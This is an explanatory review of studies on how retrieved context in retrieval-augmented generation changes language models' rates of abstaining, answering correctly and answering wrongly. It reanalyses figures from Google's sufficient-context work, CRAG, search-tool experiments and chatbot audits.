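# Evidence that retrieved context makes language models abstain less and answer with more confidence

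## Abstention and insufficient context: what is being measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step to answering questions with a language model. The search finds passages that look related to the user's question, on the web or in a company's own files, and the software puts them into the model's prompt along with the question. The model then writes its answer. In closed-book answering, the model receives only the question and relies on its parametric memory, the knowledge that training left in its weights. Developers add the search step largely because parametric memory stops at the date of training and contains nothing from private documents.

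A search of this kind always returns its best matches, whether or not any of them contains the answer. If none does, the model should ideally reply with something like "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention, which is different from refusing a harmful request. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a post for Google Research, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) described a paradox in which retrieved passages improve a model's answers overall but reduce its ability to abstain when it should. They suggested that the extra text raises the model's confidence. Before testing this, researchers have to decide what counts as abstaining, how to tell when passages are insufficient, and when a model should abstain.

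### Correct, abstained or wrong

Most of the experiments classify each response as correct, abstained or wrong. Many papers call every wrong answer a hallucination. In *Sufficient Context*, the study behind the Google post, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify the responses because string matching can reject correct answers over small differences in format. For example, it marks "August 13, 1896" wrong when the reference answer is "13 August 1896".

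Abstentions need to be counted separately because a test that counts only correct answers gives a model no credit for saying "I don't know", while a guess might score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blamed hallucination partly on common grading practices for this reason. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, instead gave one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus four for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, a model that is right with probability p expects p − 4(1 − p) points from answering, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when p is above 0.8.

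The invented figures below show why a fall in abstention is neither good nor bad by itself. Three models answer the same 100 questions. They perform alike closed-book, and with retrieved passages each abstains on 30 fewer questions.

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, closed-book | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| Model A, with passages | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
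| Model B, with passages | 30 | 20 | 50 | 38% |
| Model C, with passages | 45 | 20 | 35 | 56% |

The passages help model A answer correctly, but model B gives a wrong answer to every question on which it stops abstaining. Model C, perhaps the realistic case, gets more questions right than before but also more wrong, so its answers are slightly less likely to be correct. Its plain accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, while its average score per question under the minus-four scheme drops from −0.5 to −0.95.

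Totals can also hide changes in individual answers. If passages corrected 15 of model A's old errors while 15 of its abstentions became new errors, its row in the table would look the same, and only a question-by-question comparison would show the new errors. The three outcomes do not record confidence either, so researchers have to measure it separately, for instance by asking a model for the probability that its answer is right.

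Some responses are hard to classify as abstentions or answers. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in Minecraft, when the supplied passages predated the item. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer, which is a clear abstention. Llama 3.3 70B, working closed-book, answered 8, which is clearly wrong (the correct value is 4). Qwen3 32B said that no such item existed, so it would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as an abstention, since the model could not check the claim.

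Other graders count more kinds of response as abstention. The grading prompt of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, accepts "pointing out the issues in the user's questions" as abstention, and the prompt Joren and colleagues used puts "invalid question" in the same class as "I don't know". When Thakur and colleagues rescored their data with denials counted as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held, but those about release date and step-by-step reasoning changed. Abstention rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

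### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

Rashtchian and Juan use a trivia question to illustrate the central distinction between context that is relevant to a question and context that is sufficient to answer it. The question is: the "Page Not Found" error code takes its name from room 404, which housed the central database of error messages in what famous laboratory? One passage places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because of a typo or because the page has moved. Both passages are highly relevant, but only the first answers the question.

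Joren and colleagues define a question Q and its supplied passages C as having sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to that sort of question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. Loosely, the passages must contain everything needed for a definitive answer. Context is insufficient when the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or when the question requires specialist knowledge that the passages lack.

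Three rules deal with harder cases:

- **Several steps.** A reader may combine facts from the passages but may not invent a link between them. That Bob's mother was born in New York does not settle where Bob was born. If the passages add that his mother is Alice, and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the context is sufficient.
- **Ambiguous questions.** The passages must resolve the ambiguity and answer the question so resolved. For "What sport does Mia play?", passages reporting that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball are enough, because they cover either reading.
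- **Ambiguous passages.** "Ali lives in Paris" does not answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, use the example of asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. Answering this requires both a passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and a passage giving his birth year. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the one giving his birth year, the set still looks on topic but no longer contains the answer. Chen and colleagues also stress that the sufficiency label depends on the question and the passages, not on the model that will read them. Strong and weak models can therefore be compared on the same insufficient cases.

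The definition does not require A′ to be true. The CERN passage would still count as sufficient if the story of room 404 turned out to be a legend. Joren and colleagues chose this definition because they wanted a label that software could apply while answering a live question, when nobody has the true answer, and that would remain valid despite mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. As a result, some wrong answers given with sufficient context come from models that misread the passages or failed to combine them, while others come from models that faithfully repeated a passage that clearly supports a false answer.

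### The automatic rater

Labelling thousands of cases by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with one worked example. The model receives a question and the passages, lists the smaller questions that must be answered first, works through them, and outputs 1 if the passages are sufficient or 0 if they are insufficient. The method does not require a reference answer.

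To check the rater, human experts labelled 115 cases from four standard question sets. The researchers deliberately made the cases hard, often with passages that named the right person or place without answering the question. The rater agreed with the human labels 93% of the time with the worked example and 87% without it. Simply checking whether the reference answer appears in the passages matched the human labels 81% of the time, and that method, unlike the rater, needs the reference answer.

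This is good accuracy on a small sample of 115 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 96%. A later test was less favorable to the general approach. Chen and colleagues built pairs of closely similar sufficient and insufficient cases, and measured how often a method ranks the sufficient one higher. A frontier model asked directly about sufficiency scored 0.784 on average over six datasets, where chance is 0.5. The two figures measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But search engines tend to return near-misses, so it seems prudent to treat machine-made sufficiency labels as good on average and less reliable in close cases.

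### When abstaining is the right response

Models are often right even when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues report that leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. GPT-4o reached 61% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each chain together two to four simpler ones. A rule that made it abstain whenever the context was insufficient would have lost those correct answers.

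Joren and colleagues sorted the cases in which models answered correctly despite insufficient context into eight types. Some are lucky guesses, as on yes-or-no questions, where the odds are even. In others, the passages supply part of the answer and the model's parametric memory supplies the rest. For example, a passage may list the actresses in a film, but the model must already know which role one of them played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. Some questions are ambiguous, and the model guesses the intended reading. In many cases, the model could have answered closed-book, without the passages. The researchers think this last type explains most of the 35–62%, though they report that correct answers remained common after they removed the questions a model got right closed-book.

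Rater error could also explain some of the correct answers given with insufficient context, though its effect probably varies by dataset. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, the rater labelled 102 of 452 questions insufficient. If its error rates on the 115 hand-labelled cases carried over, about 23 of those 102 would actually have had sufficient passages, enough to account for a fair part of the correct answers there. The same calculation for MuSiQue gives about 15 of 277, which explains very little of GPT-4o's 61%. On the hand-labelled cases, which rater error cannot affect, models were right on only 8–23% of the insufficient ones, but there were only 52 of these and they were unusually difficult. Models do therefore answer some questions correctly without sufficient context, but how often they do so depends heavily on the questions.

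Such an answer counts as a success or a failure depending on whether the model was allowed to use its parametric memory. The two standards in use differ in one of four situations.

| Passages contain the answer | Model can answer closed-book | "Answer only from the passages" | "Answer if you know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer | Answer |
| No | Yes | Abstain | Answer |
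| No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, require models to "answer only from the passages". If the documents are insufficient, the model should decline, and any answer counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. They justify this rule partly as a matter of fair measurement. If the documents contain half of the facts in a full answer, a model that follows the rule can score at most 50% on an ordinary benchmark, while one that also draws on memory can score 100%, so the benchmark rewards breaking the rule. They concede in a footnote that many applications expect a model to use what it learned in training.

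Do Rosario and colleagues apply the same standard to commercial products, including one sold by their own company, CustomGPT.ai. They took 18 questions whose answers were missing from the document collection and asked each one three times. Google's Gemini-based product answered in 53 of the 54 trials. All 53 answers counted as violations, which looks severe for the 33 that were correct. Do Rosario and colleagues argue that a system that answers from memory about public facts will also do so about private documents, whose contents it has not memorized. The other 20 answers were wrong, which gives this argument some support, but 18 questions are a small sample.

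*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposing view. It counts both what the passages contain and what the model can answer closed-book as the system's knowledge, and holds that the system should abstain only when both fail. The paper also counts how often this standard gives a different verdict from judging by the passages alone. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the passages lacked the answer to 4,630 questions, and the model could answer 1,978 of these (43%) on its own. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, it could answer 105 of 1,277 (8%). The choice of standard therefore matters much more on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, and it should matter more for models with larger parametric memories.

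Under "answer if you know", a model should decline when neither the passages nor its memory supports an answer, even if it would have guessed correctly. Sun and colleagues train the model to prefer "I don't know" over the correct answer in such cases, because rewarding the correct answer would encourage speculation. This standard is harder to apply than "answer only from the passages" because it requires establishing what each model knows. Sun and colleagues do this by sampling several closed-book answers per question and setting a threshold for the share that must be correct. The questions to decline therefore differ from model to model, whereas under "answer only from the passages" they are the same for every model.

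The right standard depends on how the model is used. A tool that answers from a firm's contracts should presumably stick to the contracts, but a general assistant that withholds a fact it knows is just unhelpful. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* gives developers an instruction for each standard. One restricts the model to the supplied documents and has it decline if they are insufficient, even when the user insists. The other lets the model add some of its own knowledge if it is confident of the answer.

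Problems arise when a study mixes the two standards. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that combines passages with parametric memory and abstains when even both together are not enough, which is "answer if you know". But their prompt told the models to use "only the provided search results", so a correct answer from memory violated the prompt even though it met the study's ideal.

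Thakur and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking questions whose answers should be in neither the retrieved pages nor the model's training data. Their 300 unanswerable questions concern Minecraft features whose wiki pages appeared after 31 March 2025, while the search step covers only older pages. If a model's training data also predates the features, the model should abstain under both standards. They test for leaks by asking the same questions without retrieval and looking for suspiciously good answers.

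The instruction also affects any comparison with closed-book answering. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave three true but off-topic passages to a model told to answer only from the passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly closed-book. Every abstention was correct if judged by whether the passages contained the answer, but most were over-abstentions if judged by whether the model could have answered correctly without them. The closed-book runs needed a different instruction because they had no passages to answer from, so the difference in abstention cannot be attributed to the passages alone.

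## The same models with and without retrieved passages

The simplest way to measure the effect of retrieved passages is to ask a model the same questions with and without them in the prompt. Joren and colleagues did this with four models, and the paradox in Google's post is based on their results. How much of the change comes from the passages depends on which questions the percentages cover and on the instructions in each prompt.

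### The Google comparison

OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were proprietary models. The fourth model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, was smaller and open-weight. All four versions date from May to August 2024.

Joren and colleagues took questions from three sets: FreshQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, after dropping those with false premises, and made passages from the web pages that FreshQA's makers list as support for each answer. They used 500 questions from MuSiQue, which provides 20 passages for each question. They used another 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia and often need facts from more than one article. The researchers used search to choose passages only for HotpotQA, taking the five best matches from a copy of Wikipedia. They cut all passages off at 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their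 automatic rater found sufficient context for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, but for fewer than half of the questions in each of the other two sets.

These are the abstention rates that Joren and colleagues highlight:

| | Closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

All three models abstained less with retrieved passages, though the drop was slight for GPT-4o. The comparison counts responses and does not measure confidence, so it cannot test the suggestion that passages make models more confident.

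### Which questions the percentages cover

The paper does not name the question set beside these figures, but a caption places Gemini's 100% in FreshQA. Claude's 84.1% must also come from FreshQA, because 380 of its 452 questions rounds to 84.1%, while any rate on a set of 500 questions would be a multiple of 0.2%.

However, Claude's 52% cannot describe all of FreshQA, because Claude answered about 64% of the questions correctly with passages, which leaves only 36% for abstentions and wrong answers together. The passages were insufficient for 102 of the questions, and 53 of 102 is 52%. The published fall therefore most likely compares closed-book results on all 452 questions with results on only those 102.

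Gemini's 18.6% could be 84 of 452 questions or 19 of 102, since both round to it. The smaller group seems more likely because it matches Claude's figure and fits the paper's general finding that models given insufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain. If the percentage were of all 452 questions, Gemini would have answered only 14 of them wrongly.

If the smaller group is the right one, the published rates of correct answers and abstentions give the following counts for the 102 questions.

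| FreshQA questions with insufficient context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, closed-book | 0 | 102 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with passages | 42 | 19 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with passages | 34 | 53 | 15 |

The comparison is fair for Gemini, even though the published percentages cover different groups of questions, because Gemini abstained on every question closed-book, including these 102. With insufficient passages it answered 83 of them, and about half of those answers were wrong. Some of the correct answers probably came from passages the rater had wrongly labelled insufficient. Under the scheme that takes off four points for a wrong answer, Gemini's average drops from 0 to about −1.2 per question.

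Claude's case is less certain because it answered 72 FreshQA questions closed-book, and the paper does not show how many of them were among the 102. If Claude's abstention on those 102 did not fall, at least 49 of the 72 answers must have come from them, although they make up less than a quarter of the questions. That is possible but unlikely, so Claude probably did abstain less when it received insufficient passages. The 32-point difference between 84.1% and 52% may overstate or understate the fall.

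Across FreshQA as a whole, most of the fall in abstentions was what a user would want. Gemini abstained on every question closed-book and answered 354 correctly with passages, so it answered correctly at least 78% of the questions it stopped abstaining on. FreshQA is a favorable case because people chose its pages to support the answers. It also asks about facts that change over time, which Joren and colleagues offer as a reason for the frequent closed-book abstentions. A rate of exactly 100% still looks odd, and may mean that something in the closed-book set-up led Gemini to decline every question, whether or not it knew the answer.

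GPT-4o's figures belong to a different question set. Its 31.2% abstention rate with passages fits only HotpotQA. With passages, it answered about 79% of FreshQA and 71% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so it could not have abstained on 31.2% of either full set. Nor does 31.2% correspond to a whole number of questions in either set's insufficient-context group. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 48% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so if its 34.4% abstention rate also comes from HotpotQA, it answered 17.6% incorrectly. With passages, its wrong-answer rate would be about 9% if the 31.2% covers only questions with insufficient context, and about 4% if it covers all questions. In either case, the passages would have reduced both abstentions and wrong answers.

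The three pairs of percentages probably mix two question sets and compare whole sets with their harder parts, so they give no basis for an average across models. They support a real fall in abstention for Gemini and probably for Claude, but GPT-4o's figures are at best weak evidence that models abstain less.

### Gemma's rise in wrong answers

Rashtchian and Juan also reported in the Google post that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient context. Here too, the first percentage covers all the questions and the second covers a subset. Questions with insufficient passages may be harder, in which case Gemma would have done worse on them without context too.

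The post does not name the question set, but both percentages fit MuSiQue and no other set. They correspond to 51 of its 500 questions and 183 of the 277 with insufficient context. The choice of questions can explain at most part of the rise to 66.1%. Even if all 51 closed-book errors fell among those 277 questions, Gemma's closed-book error rate on them would have been only 18.4%. With insufficient passages in the prompt, Gemma therefore gave wrong answers to at least 132 questions that it had declined or answered correctly closed-book.

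Most of these were probably abstentions before. Gemma answered 80 of the 500 MuSiQue questions correctly with passages, and Joren and colleagues report that passages generally raised accuracy on this set. If that holds for Gemma, it answered at most 79 correctly without them. Even if all 79 had become errors, at least 53 of the 183 wrong answers would have replaced abstentions.

Gemma is a poor guide to the other models, though. It also failed on most MuSiQue and FreshQA questions when the passages were sufficient:

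| Correct answers with sufficient context | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 83.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 83.4% | 71.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 23.3% | 64.1% |

Joren and colleagues attribute Gemma's better result on HotpotQA to the smaller amount of retrieved text, so Gemma may have had trouble with long prompts in general. If so, some of its errors with insufficient passages came from the length of the text and would also have appeared with 6,000 tokens of sufficient passages.

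### What the prompts asked for

The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in selection. With passages, the prompt instructed the large models to write an accurate and concise answer using only the search results, "some of which might be irrelevant", and to begin with an explanation and end with the words "The answer is:". It included a worked example with a question, its references and an answer. The prompt did not mention "I don't know".

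The paper does not include the closed-book prompt for these models. If that prompt invited them to say "I don't know", as the one for a smaller model in the same paper did, then the invitation was removed when the passages were added, and some of the fall in abstention would come from the change of wording.

Restricting the model to the search results instead encourages it to abstain whenever the passages lack the answer. But requiring it to finish with "The answer is:" puts some pressure on it to give one. It isn't obvious which instruction has more effect, and this may vary by model. The prompt matters for the comparison with closed-book answering, which the paradox is based on, but not for the comparison between sufficient and insufficient passages, since both used the same wording.

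### Mistral 7B under matched prompts

In the same paper, Joren and colleagues ran a small experiment without this problem. They tested Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, as the baseline for an attempt to train it to abstain. In the closed-book prompt, they told the model to answer from its own knowledge, and in the other, from a given document. In both, they told it to give only the answer and to respond with "I don't know" if it was uncertain or did not know.

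| Mistral 7B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, closed-book | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% | 9% |
| MuSiQue, with passages | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 33% |
| HotpotQA, closed-book | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% | 35% |
| HotpotQA, with passages | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% | 51% |

On MuSiQue, abstention fell by 18 points, far more than would be expected by chance on 500 questions. Correct answers rose by 22.2 points and wrong answers fell by 4.2. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell by 16 points, while abstention rose from 7.6% to 9.2%, a difference of eight questions that could easily be chance.

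With retrieved passages, Mistral abstained less on one set and about as often on the other, but its share of wrong answers did not rise on either. This is hard to reconcile with a slide heading for the paper, in which Joren and colleagues wrote that models hallucinate more with RAG. A model that answers about 60% of questions wrongly without passages has many errors that passages could correct and few abstentions that they could turn into answers.

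The paper does not split Mistral's results by whether the passages were sufficient, but the totals put an upper limit on how often it abstained when they were not. With passages, Mistral abstained on 59 of the 500 MuSiQue questions. If these were the same 500 questions as in the main experiment, 277 of them had insufficient context, so Mistral abstained on at most 21% of those. Mistral could answer few MuSiQue questions closed-book, so if it had followed the "I don't know" instruction well, it should have abstained on many more of the 277.

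### CRAG: eight models on the same questions

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with closely matched prompts on *CRAG*, a benchmark that Meta built with university researchers. Its 4,409 questions cover finance, sports, music, films and general topics. Some require only a simple fact, others require a comparison, a calculation or several steps, and 12% rest on a false premise. The answers to some finance questions change within seconds.

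Yang and colleagues asked eight models 1,335 of these questions. In the closed-book prompt, they told the models to answer in as few words as possible, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and to say "invalid question" if the question assumed something false. The prompt with passages repeated these instructions and added that the references "may or may not help". If this warning has any effect, it should make a model more cautious.

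For the references, the researchers drew five web pages at random from the top ten search results and joined snippets from them until the text filled the space available, between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens for most of the models. Many prompts therefore did not contain the answer. Yang and colleagues estimated that the top five pages, read in full, would cover about 69% of the questions. They also found that for over 30% of the questions, the answer was in the search results but did not fit into the prompt. Two language models graded the responses, and the researchers averaged the grades.

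| Closed-book → with web pages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5% → 35.9% | 53.0% → 35.9% | 13.5% → 28.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.3% → 35.6% | 38.8% → 33.3% | 28.9% → 31.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% → 28.5% | 42.6% → 25.9% | 33.8% → 45.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.3% → 29.3% | 49.0% → 9.7% | 28.7% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 16.4% | 6.7% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 83.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.8% → 33.6% | 52.1% → 22.0% | 27.0% → 44.4% |
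| Falcon 40B | 10.8% → 21.9% | 47.3% → 22.5% | 41.9% → 55.5% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 9.4% → 27.5% | 81.9% → 36.0% | 8.7% → 36.5% |

All eight models abstained less with the web pages and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. On average, abstention fell from 46% to 23%. Correct answers rose by about a third of that drop, and wrong answers by about two thirds.

GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate model but gained little from web pages. Its abstention rate fell by 17 percentage points, while its share of correct answers rose by only 2.4 points and its share of wrong answers more than doubled. Of the questions it answered, it got 71% right closed-book and only 56% right with web pages. Llama 3 70B changed much less, and its small rise in wrong answers could be due to chance. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model as well as on the pages.

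Yang and colleagues also compute a score that adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. This penalty for wrong answers is much milder than minus four, but seven of the eight models still scored lower with web pages than without them. The exception, Llama 3 70B, gained about one point out of 100.

When the researchers added brief entries from a knowledge graph (a database of facts about subjects such as people, companies and films), GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate fell a little further, from 35.9% to 33.6%, but its correct answers rose by 5.4 points and its wrong answers fell by 3.1. Yang and colleagues attribute the general benefit of these entries to their brevity and precision. In a third set-up, with the knowledge graph and up to 50 web pages, GPT-4 Turbo answered 43.6% of questions correctly but abstained on only 26.3% and answered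 30.1% wrongly.

The benefit also depended on how well known the subject was. In that third set-up, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 4 points for the most popular subjects but rose by 7 points for less popular subjects and 6 points for obscure ones. This may be because the model already knew a fair amount about popular subjects, so the extra text could disrupt more behavior that was already correct.

CRAG is stronger evidence than the Google comparison because it covers the same 1,335 questions in both conditions, so question selection cannot explain the result, and because its prompts differ mainly in the passages. However, Yang and colleagues do not split the responses by whether the prompt contained the answer, so some of the new errors may come from models misreading passages that did contain it. All eight models also date from April 2024 or earlier.

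The contrast with Mistral probably reflects differences in both the models and the passages. Most of the CRAG models abstained on about 40% or more of the questions without retrieved passages, so their abstention rates could fall a long way. MuSiQue's passages belong to a set designed to be answerable. CRAG's web pages came from an ordinary search engine, and much of their text never reached the model, so they were less likely to turn an abstention into a correct answer.

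### Newer models that decide when to search

In the comparisons so far, the researchers placed passages in every prompt. Many newer systems instead let the model decide whether to search and what to search for. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool. With the tool, each model could search an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

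Half of their 1,188 questions have no proper answer, so a good model should abstain on them with or without search. This avoids a problem with FreshQA and CRAG, where a fall in abstention may be an improvement. Some of the unanswerable questions concern things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). For each unanswerable question, the researchers found an answerable one of similar length and meaning.

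Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, Xie and colleagues report that the average abstention rate fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative decline of 12.8%. The absolute drop may be slightly smaller than these averages' 7 percentage points, because the results for the separate kinds of question average to about 54% without search.

One model accounts for much of it. Abstention by Hermes3-3B, a small open-weight model, dropped by more than half, to 27.5%. The other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average:

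| Abstention on unanswerable questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| o4-mini | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.0% | 50.5% |

With about 594 unanswerable questions per model, a change of two or three points in any one row could be chance, but seven of the eight moved in the same direction, so there is probably a small effect. Excluding Hermes3-3B, abstention fell by about four points on both questions with false premises and questions with missing information, but it did not fall on questions about things nobody knows (63.1% without search and 63.5% with it). Some of the fall on questions with missing information is fairly harmless, because a model that replies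 "Tbilisi" to the question about Georgia has made a reasonable guess at the intended meaning.

Xie and colleagues also raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini step by step from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept declining. Because the model and questions stayed the same, these results are stronger evidence that searching caused the decline than a single before-and-after comparison would be.

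A further experiment gives some idea of how much the prompt matters. With search switched on, the researchers told six of the models that abstaining was a valid response to an unanswerable question. The models' average abstention rate rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while their accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. This one instruction had about four times the effect that search had on the eight models above. The missing closed-book prompt in the Google study is therefore a serious gap, because a difference in wording could explain a fall several times as large as GPT-4o's, though it is unlikely to explain all of Gemini's.

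These results come closest to a newer replication, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is a current flagship. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) offers more recent evidence that search improves accuracy. It tested seven configurations of search-equipped models. When all of them received the same search results, enabling search raised their accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points. Those figures don't separate abstentions from wrong answers, so the gain could have come from fewer of either.

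The remaining errors in the study included outdated answers, which models gave in 6.4% of cases when they relied on the short snippets in the search results and in 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so the cases may differ in other ways. But the finding is consistent with CRAG, where prompts made up of snippets produced many new errors.

### Commercial chatbots after the arrival of web search

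Evidence from chatbots in everyday use is more worrying and much harder to interpret. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news, debunk them or decline to respond. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots declined 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, while the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard blames the adoption of real-time web search, which it says led chatbots to treat unreliable sites as credible.

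The remaining responses were debunks, which rose from 51% to 65%, an improvement The Decoder also noted. Non-responses fell by 31 points, while debunks rose by 14 points and repeated falsehoods by 17. This resembles the CRAG results, in which good and bad answers both increased and abstentions fell.

However, NewsGuard did not test the same chatbots with search on and off, and search was not the only change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that developers had also updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts instead of declining. Either change could reduce non-responses, and the audit cannot separate their effects. Not every non-response was an abstention in the sense used here, either. Some chatbots had cited their training cutoff, which is an admission of ignorance, but others had refused to discuss sensitive topics.

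The result also depends heavily on which months are compared. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put false claims at 20% and non-responses at 5% across 11 chatbots. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown almost the same drop in non-responses, but a rise of only two points in false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced with NewsGuard, was also more favorable, reporting that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

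Search alone is also a poor explanation for the results of individual companies. Euronews (2025) reported that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero in August 2024 to 46% a year later, while Mistral's stayed at 37%. But Perplexity was already a search product in 2024, when Yang and colleagues included it among the commercial systems they tested on CRAG, so the addition of web search did not cause its decline.

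## Experiments in which added passages raise abstention

In CRAG and most of the other comparisons so far, models abstained less once they had retrieved passages, but other experiments found large rises in abstention. The newest, *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, October 2026), reported that five retrieved abstracts raised one model's abstention rate from 4.0% to 49.8% and another's from 22.6% to 74.9%. Two older studies varied the passages more systematically, and their results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the passages match the question.

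### Five abstracts and a multiple-choice question

Munin is open-source software from Leipzig University that lets research groups have a model answer from their own collection of papers. Fischer and colleagues tested it on 199 multiple-choice questions from LitQA2, a biology benchmark about the contents of published papers. The source paper for every question was in the collection. They compared closed-book answers with simple RAG runs, in which the software placed the five best-matching documents before the question and the model answered in a single step. These documents were abstracts, which often omit the details needed to answer such questions.

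The published rates correspond to these numbers of questions:

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, closed-book | 67 | 45 | 79 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with abstracts | 25 | 149 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, closed-book | 77 | 8 | 114 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with abstracts | 42 | 99 | 58 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, closed-book | 81 | 6 | 87 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with abstracts | 20 | 12 | 5 | 162 |

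The accuracy of the two Qwen models, open-weight models from Alibaba, fell by 21 and 18 percentage points. Fischer and colleagues conclude that this simple form of retrieval is worse than none. Whether it is worse depends on how heavily errors are penalized, because wrong answers fell by more than correct ones. Under the scheme that deducts four points for a wrong answer, Qwen3.6's average score rises from −1.25 to −0.38 and Qwen3.8's from −1.90 to −0.95.

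However, the models chose which extra questions to decline only slightly better than chance. Of the questions it answered, Qwen3.6 got 46% right closed-book and 50% right with the abstracts, while Qwen3.8 got 40% and 42% right. Declining questions at random would have left these shares unchanged.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that the models treated the abstracts as authoritative, found that the answer was missing, and declined without trying their parametric memory. They did not test this explanation. Their paper does not include the prompts for these runs, so it is unclear whether the prompts restricted the models to the documents or invited them to abstain. If the RAG prompt restricted them to the documents, many of the abstentions simply followed that instruction, as in *In RAG We Trust?*, where a model given the same instruction declined every question. The RAG runs were also the baseline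 Munin was meant to beat, so they probably do not represent simple retrieval at its best.

The third model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, failed differently. With the abstracts, it ended its turn without a final message on 162 of the 199 questions, while its explicit abstentions rose only from 6 to 12. It also left 25 questions blank closed-book, so the abstracts worsened an existing problem. If blank responses counted as abstentions, the abstention rate would rise from 16% to 87%, but a blank response is not a decision to decline. Fischer and colleagues deliberately used the same prompts for every model, including models trained to expect tools that these runs did not provide.

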